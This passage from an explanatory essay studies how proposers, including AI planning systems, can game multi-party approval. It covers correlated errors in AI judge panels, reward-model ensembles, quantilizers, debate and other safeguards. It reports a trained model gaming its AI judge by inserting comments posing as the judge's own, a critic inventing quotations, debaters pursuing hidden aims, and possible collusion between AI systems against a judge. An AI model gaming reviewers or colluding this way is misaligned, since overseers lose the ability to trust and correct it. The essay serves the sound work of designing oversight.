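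These figures apply to flaws that occur by accident. A proposer that can choose the flaw will choose one the veto holders can't detect, and its plan will pass every time. Even if the five parties' errors are independent, a search through a million bad plans would find about ten that fool all five. Adding veto holders still makes the proposer's task harder, because its plan has to fool all of them.

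The calculation also assumes that every party would refuse a plan with the flaw. If the plan harms only the fishing community, the city and the farmers may notice the harm and accept the plan anyway. Giving four such parties a veto leaves the chance of a miss at 10%. A new veto mainly protects the party that holds it and anyone whose interests that party shares.

### How deadlock changes what passes

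Each new veto holder also blocks some honest proposals because people want different things. Suppose a proposer has 1,000 honest proposals, and each veto holder independently finds half of them acceptable. The proposer also has 10 proposals that exploit an error all the veto holders share, so every veto holder accepts them.

| Veto holders | Honest proposals that pass | Gamed proposals that pass | Gamed share of what passes |
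|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 5 | 31 | 10 | 24% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 91% |

Extra veto holders block nearly all the proposals that aren't gamed, and they don't let any more gamed ones through. A proposal that ten parties have accepted is therefore much more suspect than one that a single party has accepted, though most people would conclude the opposite.

The effect depends on how far the veto holders' interests differ. If they all found the same 500 honest proposals acceptable, the gamed share would stay at 2% however many veto holders there were. The effect also depends on the veto holders sharing the same flaws. If each of the 10 gamed proposals had an independent 10% chance of fooling each veto holder, five veto holders would almost certainly stop them all.

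Deadlock can also change what a proposer learns. With ten veto holders, an honest proposer would need about 1,000 attempts to get one plan accepted. A planning system trained on past approvals would then learn mostly from gamed plans, even if nobody wrote those plans to deceive.

### How many independent reviewers a panel contains

Researchers have measured shared errors mainly in panels of AI judges, which developers use to grade the output of other models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models labeled pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair also had labels from 100 people, and a model's label counted as an error when it differed from the most common human label.

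The effective number of reviewers is the number of independent reviewers who would carry as much information as the panel. For k judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ, it is

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k, but correlated errors cancel less well, so the variance falls only by the factor in the formula. Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent judges if φ is 0, but to only one if φ is 1.

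In the main test, with 1,000 sentence pairs, the average correlation φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could bring that number close to 1/φ, about 2.6, but not past it. The first five judges already provided 90% of what all nine did.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. About half of these errors came from a shared tendency to see a contradiction where most people did not. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge.

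Some of this correlation could arise because certain pairs are hard to judge. Kohli controlled for difficulty, measured by how much the human labelers disagreed, and found that it explained only a small part of the shortfall from independent voting. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference to the correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it.

Panels of people did better, with ten human labels worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But Kohli estimated the human figure by drawing at random from the 100 labels for each pair, which treats people as interchangeable. The estimate therefore misses errors shared by particular people, such as engineers who trained together. The comparison also measures both groups against the human majority, which favors people where that majority is wrong.

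Larger panels show the same limit. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same three kinds of task and found that together they amounted to between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. The models were worth more, between 2.3 and 3.8 people, for estimating what share of people would choose each label.

Unanimous judges are still sometimes very reliable. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models, each with three sets of instructions, to check product information for an online store. These 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. An expert reviewed 100 of the cases in which all 21 agreed with the program-generated label, and overturned none. But the facts were fairly simple, such as whether a description supported the color "silver", and nobody had searched for descriptions that would fool the judges.

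For an approval check, the effective number leaves out something important, because it depends only on how pairs of reviewers err together. What matters to the proposer is how often all of them miss the same flaw. Suppose three reviewers each miss half of all flaws, and any two of them both miss a quarter. No pair's errors are correlated, so the effective number is 3. Yet this is compatible with all three missing 25% of flaws, 12.5% of flaws or none at all:

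| Pattern of misses | All three miss | Exactly two miss | Exactly one misses | None miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common blind spots | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Independent | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Complementary | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% |

A low effective number is therefore a useful warning, but a high one doesn't rule out shared blind spots. The share of pairs that fooled all nine judges, 5.1%, is more relevant to a veto holder.

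### Why disagreement does not reveal shared error

A proposer's opponents cannot tell from the reviewers' disagreement alone whether all the reviewers have overestimated a plan's value. Suppose three reviewers estimate the value at 5, 6 and 7. They would disagree by the same amount whether the true value was 6, with errors of −1, 0 and 1, or 1, with errors of 4, 5 and 6.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove in general that when AI judges give numerical scores, no analysis of the scores alone can separate an answer's true quality from the error the judges share. If we add any amount to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error, the scores stay the same. Disagreement among the judges reveals only their individual errors, which averaging mostly removes anyway. Finding the shared error requires outside evidence, such as a measurement of what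 the plan did.

The paper also shows how shared error limits what a panel can do against a search. Suppose a proposer compares K candidates and picks the one with the highest average score. If the judges' errors average zero over all the candidates and are no more prone to extremes than a bell curve with variance v, the average score of the winner exceeds its true quality by no more than

√(2v log K)

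on average. Here v describes the error that remains after averaging across the judges. If every judge's errors have variance 1, v is 1 divided by the effective number of reviewers. The next table works out the bound for a panel with the correlation that Kohli found.

| Panel | Best of 1,000 plans | Best of 1,000,000 plans |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Nine independent reviewers | 1.2 | 1.8 |
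| Nine reviewers, correlation 0.39 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Unlimited reviewers, correlation 0.39 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Nine independent reviewers cut the bound on overstatement to a third of its value for a single reviewer, while nine correlated ones cut it only to about two-thirds. Adding any number of reviewers with the same correlation would barely reduce it further. The bound still rises as the proposer searches more widely, just as it does for a single reviewer.

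The bound applies to averaged scores, whereas an approval check requires every party's estimate to be high enough. If the parties all want the same thing, unanimity is stricter than averaging, because the lowest estimate can't overstate the plan's value by more than the average does. But if they want different things, a small average error doesn't protect a party whose own error is large. For example, if the city and the farmers judge a plan correctly and the fishing community overrates it by 6, the average error is 2, but the community may accept a loss of 6.

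### Taking the lowest score

In AI training, the closest equivalent to a veto is scoring each answer with several reward models and counting only the lowest score, so that an answer scores well only if every model rates it highly. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this with groups of five reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used the same design as Gao and colleagues, in which a larger model stands in for human judgment. In some tests, they also mislabeled a quarter of the training comparisons, because people often disagree about which answer is better.

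When a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers and the system picked one, ranking the answers by the lowest of their five scores led to no overoptimization. Ranking them by their average score did lead to overoptimization when the training data contained mistakes. One model that greatly overrates a bad answer can pull up its average, but the lowest score stays low as long as at least one model scores it correctly.

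Reinforcement learning optimized the scores harder, and the lowest-score rule reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model eliminated the rest. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger and made the answers noticeably worse. Most of the benefit of using several reward models came from the first four or five.

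Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They trained reward models on human judgments of summaries and of an assistant's answers, instead of a larger model's judgments. They also compared two kinds of group. In one, the five members started from the same pretrained model (one that had already learned from a large body of text) and differed only in their later training. In the other, each member was pretrained separately.

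All the reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about optimized answers. Reward models with the same pretraining were less likely to expose one another's mistakes. In one summarization test, answers chosen using a single reward model beat the original system's answers 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with a group of reward models that shared pretraining, and to 90% with a group that was pretrained separately.

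Some flaws persisted even when the reward models were pretrained separately. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to roughly half. In the human judgments used to train the reward models, lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. Training a model to write better summaries made them twice as long, with more text copied from the original. Training for accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers, presumably because a summary that claims less is less likely to be wrong. The reward models all gave higher scores to these features, even in answers unlike any in their training data. Those tests averaged the scores, but taking the lowest score wouldn't help much when every reward model scores the same features highly.

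The lowest-score rule can also reject a good answer because a single reward model underrates it. Eisenstein and colleagues found the rule worse overall than the alternatives, though on one task with smaller reward models it did slightly better than averaging. In a later test by Afrin and Shihab, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. The lowest-score rule picked a right answer 10.8% of the time and the average 10.0%, a difference of one problem. The model writing the answers was very weak, so the test was unlikely to detect a modest advantage for either rule.

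These results fit the invented example with invisible flaws. Requiring every reviewer's approval protects well against plans that fool one reviewer but poorly against plans that fool them all. However, the reward models in these experiments always scored every answer in full, whereas people can decide how carefully to look.

### Leaving the checking to others

Checking a plan takes time and money, so a party may hope that somebody else will do it. Suppose an unchecked plan costs each party 10 units on average, a check costs 1 unit, and one party's check protects everybody. A party on its own will check. If several parties decide separately, each has a reason to check only if there is at least a 10% chance that nobody else will.

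In the balanced case, each party skips the check just often enough that the chance of none of the others checking is 10%. With two parties, each skips it 10% of the time, so there is a 1% chance that nobody checks. With five, each skips it 56% of the time, and the chance that nobody checks rises to 5.6%. With ten, it is 7.7%. Each added party makes the others more likely to skip the check, and this outweighs the chance that the added party checks.

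Relying on each other's judgment can also lead veto holders to approve a proposal they would otherwise reject. Bardhi and Guo found that a proposer prefers smaller groups, but their model lets parties examine evidence without effort. Caillaud and Tirole (2007) found in *Consensus Building* that when examining evidence takes effort, a proposer does best by choosing whom to inform and using that party's approval to win over the rest.

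In an example with made-up numbers, a party gains 1 unit from a good plan, loses 1 from a bad one, and can find out which it is by spending 0.2 units studying a report that only the proposer can supply. The fishing community thinks there is a 15% chance that the plan is good for it. Checking would bring it 0.15 units on average, which is less than the 0.2 it would spend, so it refuses the plan without studying the report.

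Now the city gets a veto too. The plan has a 25% chance of being good for the city, and whenever it is good for the community it is also good for the city. A check is worth 0.25 units to the city, so the city studies the report and accepts the plan if it is good for the city. Once the city accepts, the chance that the plan is good for the community is 0.15/0.25, or 60%, so the community accepts without checking. Adding a veto holder has raised the plan's chance of passing from zero to 25%.

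The community gains 0.05 units on average, although it sometimes accepts a plan that is bad for it. It would gain twice as much if it read the report after the city accepted, because it could then refuse those bad plans. But the plan would then pass only 15% of the time, so the proposer gives the report to the city but not the community.

How much protection additional veto holders provide depends heavily on how alike the parties' interests are. Caillaud and Tirole show that under unanimity, a proposer does better when one party's benefit from a project makes it likelier that the others benefit too. Each acceptance then carries more weight with the remaining parties, and the proposer has to inform fewer of them. If the community's interests had been unrelated to the city's, the city's acceptance would not have changed the community's mind.

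### Voting as if everyone else had agreed

Even parties that have all studied a plan may defer to one another. A party's acceptance matters only if everyone else accepts, so a party with doubts may reason that the others must have seen something reassuring. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, used this reasoning to question the unanimity rule for juries. They showed that the rule can produce many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

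Suppose a plan is equally likely to be good or bad for everyone. Each party has private evidence that is correct 80% of the time, and the parties can't share it. In the table, parties either follow their own evidence or vote strategically, each choosing its best response to how the others vote.

| Veto holders | Bad plans accepted, own evidence | Good plans refused, own evidence | Bad plans accepted, strategic | Good plans refused, strategic |
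|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 36% | 4% | 36% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67% | 11% | 37% |
| 10 | nearly 0% | 89% | 13% | 37% |

If veto holders each follow their own evidence, ten of them accept almost no bad plans but refuse most of the good ones. Strategic veto holders avoid that deadlock by sometimes accepting plans despite unfavorable evidence. In a group of five, a veto holder with unfavorable evidence accepts 56% of the time. As a result, ten strategic veto holders accept more bad plans than two do. Counting both bad plans accepted and good plans refused, the ten are wrong 25% of the time, compared with 20% for one party deciding alone.

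Strategic voting is sensible here because the parties' evidence is independent, so four favorable votes outweigh one unfavorable signal. But if a proposer has exploited a shared error, the four votes may all rest on the same mistake. A party that has noticed the flaw may then discount its own evidence and approve the plan, although its refusal alone would have stopped it.

Experiments suggest that people reason this way, at least partly. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people faced a decision like a jury's. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. Individual votes fitted the theory well, but group decisions departed from its predictions.

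Juries also talk before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication and mistrials to the model and finds general conditions under which jurors can do no better than vote honestly. Under those conditions, requiring unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other voting rule. The parties to a water plan can usually talk too, possibly for months, so the pessimistic result is less likely to apply to them unless the proposer keeps them apart or they have reasons to mislead one another.

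A proposer's advice can even help the people voting on its proposal. *Persuading an Informed Committee* (Bobkova and Klein, 2020), a preliminary paper, studies three voters who have private evidence and also hear a public recommendation from an adviser who always wants approval. The adviser commits in advance to a rule for making recommendations, and the voters know the rule. The voters end up better off than if they had voted on their private evidence alone.

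In the example with 80% accurate evidence, three strategic parties without the adviser accept 8% of bad plans and refuse 37% of good ones. The adviser's best rule is to recommend every good plan and a quarter of the bad ones, the most a doubtful party will tolerate. The parties follow the recommendations, so they accept 25% of bad plans and refuse no good ones. Their overall error rate falls from 22% to 12.5%.

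The adviser helps because it knows whether the plan is good and has committed to revealing part of what it knows. If the parties were wrong about its rule for recommending plans, and it actually recommended all of them, they would accept every bad plan. The result supports seeking the proposer's information, but not trusting a recommendation whose basis nobody can check.

### Which additions help

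Adding one reviewer who brings different information can reduce missed flaws more than adding many who are individually better. The five parties in the earlier example let through slightly more than 5% of flaws because some flaws are invisible to them. Adding a hydrologist who misses half of all flaws, independently of the others, cuts that to about 2.5%, while adding any number of experts who share the parties' blind spots leaves it at about 5%.

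The experiments with AI judges support this. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members, ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy, with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The stronger models had mostly given the same judgments, so adding weaker ones made the panels' errors more varied and their majority votes 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate.

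Veto holders' methods need to differ at a basic level. Scarinci and colleagues found that three models with one set of instructions each were right 91.8% of the time, while a single model with three sets of instructions was right 89.9% of the time. Similarly, separate pretraining helped more than separate later training in the reward-model experiments. But using different suppliers doesn't guarantee independence. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each consisted of judges from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93. Likewise, two consulting firms that use the same river model may be no more independent than two employees of one firm.

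Adding a veto holder with different interests can protect people in a way that better information can't. If only a village depends on the wetlands, giving the village a veto protects it in a way that no number of expert reviewers for the city would. More vetoes also mean more deadlock, so a new veto makes most sense for a party that could suffer serious harm and that no other veto holder would protect.

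When the problem is that veto holders lack information, they can often get it without adding another veto. In the deadlock example, with five parties, 24% of accepted proposals were gamed. If the parties hire a hydrologist who recognizes half of the gamed proposals and raises no false alarms, the gamed share falls to 14%. If they instead double the number of veto holders, and the new ones have the same blind spot, the share rises to 91%. The hydrologist would help less if the proposer submitted only proposals with flaws the hydrologist misses, but the proposer would first have to find out which flaws those are.

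## Safeguards that make approval harder to game

Hiring a hydrologist improves the review. Another approach is to limit the proposer's search so that the proposer rarely reaches plans that reviewers misjudge.

### Limiting the search

Armstrong proposed satisficing as a remedy for marketing worlds, but a system that needs only a good enough option might still delegate the task to a maximizer, since maximizing is an effective way to clear a threshold. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the quantilizer, a more exact version of satisficing that MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor devised. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, such as the plans human planners might write, weighted by how likely they are to write each one. It ranks these plans by estimated value and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

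A plan in the top fraction q becomes 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, and the quantilizer never picks any other plan. Expected harm therefore can't rise by more than a factor of 1/q. If the planners' plans have a 0.0001 chance of doing serious harm and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's choice has at most a 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01 chance. It reaches that limit only if every harmful plan ranks in the top 1%. With q = 0.0001 the limit is 1, so it gives no protection.

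*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The hard part is getting a trusted distribution, a problem the paper also raises. The planning system's million drafts can't serve as one, because 99% of them are bad. Even among the drafts that would pass, 9% are bad. If those all rank in the top tenth, a random pick from that tenth would be bad 90% of the time.

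Plans by human planners are a better source, but nobody has enough of them to know how safe they are. To be 95% sure that at most 1 in 10,000 does serious harm, we would need about 30,000 past plans, none of which did serious harm. A model that imitates the planners could supply any number of plans, but the limit would then depend on how often the imitations do harm. And if the planners advanced in their careers by getting plans approved, their plans may already favor whatever gets approved.

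Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee can also fail if the ranking underestimates some plans. For example, if half the trusted plans have a hidden benefit of 10 and half have a hidden harm of 10, they look safe on average, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only from the harmful half.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games, using records of people playing. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. A system that maximized the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximizers at the real goal in all three games. They clearly beat imitation of the human players in only one game and did somewhat worse in the other two. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from staying close to what people do.

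MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated decisions. If a harm requires three steps, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses each one, the harm can become up to a million times as likely. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that weaker optimization will reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard. People use a planning system partly to find plans that human planners would almost never write, and a quantilizer will rarely choose those.

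### Giving the proposer an opponent

Veto holders who can't tell what a summary leaves out could also hear from someone who wants them to refuse. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, assuming the decision-maker can verify what they present. A sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition, since it can infer that withheld information is unfavorable. For other decision-makers, competition is generally insufficient, but it can work when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. For example, two construction firms that would both profit from a dam have no reason to show the fishing community the figures for dry years, but a firm that profits only if the community refuses will look for them.

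AI researchers study this idea as part of scalable oversight, which covers ways for people or weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole problem if the debaters can narrow their disagreement to a small point. A critic of the water plan might argue that the river will run too low in August, then that the flow forecast is wrong, and finally that the forecast uses a gauge reading that differs from the published record, so that the judge only has to look up the reading.

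In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about stories that only the debaters, not the judges, could read. A program checked the debaters' quotations against the text.

| Help for the judge | AI judges' accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser, assigned the right answer half the time | 54% | 78% |
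| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

The researchers also had the models write several arguments and keep the one that another model found most persuasive. Selecting for approval in this way made judges more accurate when two debaters argued against each other, but less accurate when a single adviser argued unopposed.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) got less encouraging results from a broader test in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which used nine sets of questions, including math and logic. Debate beat a single adviser with a randomly assigned side on all nine. It clearly improved on a judge answering alone only when the debaters had read an article that the judge had not, and even then it did no better than giving the judge the article. Veto holders with time to read may therefore gain more from full documents than from advocates.

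When the single adviser could choose its side, as a real proposer does, the judge found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting right ones.

### Newer experiments with debate

People still make many mistakes after a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied 507 people judging claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single adviser made no significant difference. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

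*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports tests of five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. The stronger model in each pair proposed and criticized answers, and the weaker one judged them. In three pairs, the judge accepted a smaller share of wrong answers with the critic, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many right ones. In the other two, the critic had no effect. It helped only where it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarizing them. A single critique brought nearly all the benefit, which helps veto holders who have little time.

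In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write math solutions that a weaker AI judge would accept. Without a critic, the model soon learned to game the judge, often by inserting comments that posed as the judge's own. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. When the researchers trained a critic alongside it and rewarded the critic for rejections, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for much longer. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because developers who can't measure accuracy don't know when to stop training.

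The critic learned to game the judge too. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words fixed this but kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Against a weaker judge, it routinely invented quotations. An opponent that gains from every refusal can block good plans in the same way.

Unlike a math problem with a correct answer, a fishing community's decision depends partly on its values. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions and found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. If both debaters are copies of one model, the debater assigned the side that model favors may therefore be more persuasive.

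### Arguments too large to check

A dishonest debater may be able to break a false claim into many difficult smaller ones, so that nobody can find which one is wrong even if everyone knows that one is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a debate between a prover, which breaks the claim into smaller claims, and an estimator, which states how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then pick a probability that it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can find the flaw, the estimator can win by giving low probabilities that the prover can't show to be unreasonable.

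An honest estimator needs about as much computing power as a dishonest prover. However, the method rejects correct arguments whose conclusions depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims, so an approval check based on it would reject a good plan justified by such an argument.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator's probabilities with spot checks. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the proposer says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so the proposer has misreported at least 17 of the 66. A critic who checks one at random has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false report, and 16 independent checks have a 99% chance. If the proposer says that only 50 papers support the claim, one false report could change the answer, and the critic would have to check all 50. The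 rules therefore let the critic win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors.

Checking gets harder when the smaller claims rest on still smaller ones. With three such layers, the chance of reaching a false report in one run falls to 1 in 64, so it takes about 290 runs to have a 99% chance of catching the proposer. That is still far fewer than the 970,000 claims at the bottom. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) similarly finds that a judge may need to inspect very little of a debate to reach the correct verdict.

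But a debate can influence other beliefs even when its verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can keep winning while pursuing a hidden aim through how it chooses, frames and orders accurate claims. In their mathematical model, biases too small to change the result can add up over many rounds. For example, a planning system might fairly win an argument about a dam while shaping what the community believes about the next project. They propose checking for biases that persist across rounds, but this takes more work and limits only the strategy they studied.

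Oversight also gets harder as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) gave AI systems chess-style ratings based on games between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it. In chess, a 400-point gap means that the stronger player wins about 10 games in 11. With a gap of that size in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, assuming the best available chain of intermediate overseers, but only 10.0% of the time in finding faults that a model had deliberately hidden in code. Both rates fall further for stronger systems.

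### When both debaters want approval

Debate relies on the debaters having opposing goals. Engels and colleagues note that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, but do not examine that possibility.

A critic that secretly gains from approval can make debate worse than having no critic. Suppose 30% of plans have a serious flaw, and a committed critic would report 80% of those flaws. If that critic reports nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 8%. But if the critic gains from approval and never reports a flaw, the chance is still 30%, while the veto holders believe it is 8%.

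A critic may share the proposer's interest in approval, as when two consultants both hope for work on the dam or two AI systems have both learned from approvals. A reward for finding flaws works only if it exceeds what the critic would gain from approval, so a critic who gains 10 units from approval and 4 from reporting a flaw will stay silent. Rewarding every refusal instead encourages critics to invent objections. Rewarding only flaws that someone independent confirms avoids both problems, but requires another investigation. The fishing community may do better to hire its own critic from a firm with no prospect of work on the project.

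### One text and separate votes

Sending every veto holder the same document makes tailoring harder, as the Boeing case suggests. The document can still come with short summaries of each veto holder's concerns, as long as every veto holder receives all of them. But veto holders still can't tell from a shared document what the proposer left out, and each may have more to read.

Veto holders can also consult one another, but it matters whether they share facts or press each other to agree. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading a debate and then taking a majority vote raised groups' accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. In groups that talked after reading the debate, discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

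In panels of three AI judges that were copies of one model, requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time when the panel had to agree, compared with 25.1% when it did not. In an approval check, the party that changes its mind may be the only one that has noticed a flaw in the proposal. It would therefore be better for the parties to record their own judgments first, share what they know, and then vote separately.

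The participants in Carro and colleagues' study had all read the same debate, so they had little new information to share with each other. The two groups of regulators in the Boeing case had different information, so sharing it would probably have helped much more.

### Evidence the proposer does not control

In the earlier dam example, a perfectly accurate study was worth 0.3 units on average to the fishing community, while the proposer's lenient study was worth nothing. The community should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.3 units to commission its own. If it can't afford to, it can ask the proposer to commit in advance to what it will measure and report.

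Drug trials offer some evidence that choosing the measure of success beforehand makes approval harder to game. If a company measures 20 independent outcomes of a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one to report. If it must name one outcome beforehand, the chance is 5%. In 2000, the US government opened a public registry where researchers can record their plans. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 on 55 large, publicly funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Medicine also changed in other ways over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

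A planning system could similarly be required to register its forecasts before running them. The fishing community would then know that there were 20 forecasts, not just the three it was shown. Someone other than the proposer would need to keep the register. The proposer could still choose to forecast something uninformative, such as the river's average yearly flow.

Veto holders can also wait until the plan is final to choose what to inspect. Volkswagen's software could cheat emissions tests because the company knew the test conditions in advance. Random inspection is good at finding widespread problems but much worse at finding a fact that appears on only one page. If 50 pages of a 1,000-page plan contain signs of a flaw, a reader who picks 50 pages at random has a 93% chance of seeing at least one of them. If only one page does, the chance is 5%.

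Another option is a reviewer whose judgments the proposer has never trained against or tried to predict. The veto holders can't be replaced, but they can hire a new adviser for each plan. This helps less if the new adviser has the same blind spots as the old one. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the effects of optimizing for persuasion carried over to AI judges that weren't used in the optimization. A new reviewer also offers less protection as it reviews more plans. If it has an independent 10% chance of missing each flawed plan, a proposer that can keep submitting new flawed plans has a 90% chance of getting at least one through in 22 attempts, so the number of attempts needs a limit.

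### Approval that can lapse

Veto holders could approve a plan for a few years and then decide whether to renew it. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment suggests this would help, because customers judged a chatbot's advice much more accurately once they knew how their purchases had turned out. If the fishing community loses 1 unit a year under a 30-year water plan, it loses 30 units by mistakenly approving the whole plan. With a three-year trial, it could refuse renewal and lose only 3.

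A trial won't reveal damage that takes longer to appear, such as a slowly falling aquifer, and the proposer might arrange for the first three years to go unusually well. Refusing may also become harder, because once the city has built houses that depend on the extra water, ending the plan could be worse for everyone than never starting it. The old allocation must therefore remain available, and the plan should end automatically unless every veto holder renews it.

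A conditional approval can take years to end. In 2011, the US Food and Drug Administration approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker run a further trial. The results, reported in 2019, showed no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

Judging one step at a time can also change what an AI system learns. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes work by Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who combined a reviewer's approval of each step with training that ignored later consequences. This can keep a system from learning to game its reward through a series of steps, but it doesn't protect against a single step that the reviewer misjudges.

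### Responsibility after approval

If the proposer has to pay for harm that appears later, it has less to gain from a mistaken approval. The payment must be large enough to allow for the chance that nobody discovers the harm. Suppose a water company gains 5 units from a flawed plan, and the damage has a 50% chance of being traced to the company. A penalty of 5 would cost it 2.5 on average, so the plan would still be profitable. The penalty would have to exceed 10 to make the plan unprofitable.

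One of Boeing's penalties equaled the company's own estimate of what simulator training would cost. On its own, a penalty of that size would deter only a company certain to be caught, but Boeing's total payments were far larger.

Making a company pay for the harm it causes works poorly when the harm takes decades to appear, because the company may no longer exist. Requiring a deposit that the company gets back only if the river stays healthy would help, but it would also keep out smaller firms with good plans. The company also has a reason to hide the damage, so someone else needs to measure it. An AI system can't pay compensation, so the responsibility has to fall on the company that runs it.

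### What the safeguards cost

Every additional check takes time and money and prolongs the status quo. Checks also block some good plans. Suppose each of four independent safeguards stops 80% of bad plans and wrongly stops 10% of good ones. Together they let through only 0.16% of bad plans but also block 34% of good ones. That is a poor trade-off if the status quo is failing and few bad plans reach the veto holders anyway.

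Organizations may also skip safeguards they are able to use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight organizations carry out, and notes that they may forgo oversight because of financial cost or negligence.

A proposer that learns from its results will also start to optimize against the safeguards. If it raises the share of bad plans that get past each of the four checks from 20% to 70%, 24% of bad plans will get through all four. The safeguards will still block just as many good plans. Veto holders can watch for gaming by keeping one accurate check out of the proposer's training and rewards. If the proposer's plans do better and better on the other checks but no better on that one, it is probably gaming them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues detected gaming this way in their math experiment, where they kept the correct answers out of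 the training with AI judges and used those answers only to measure the model's performance.
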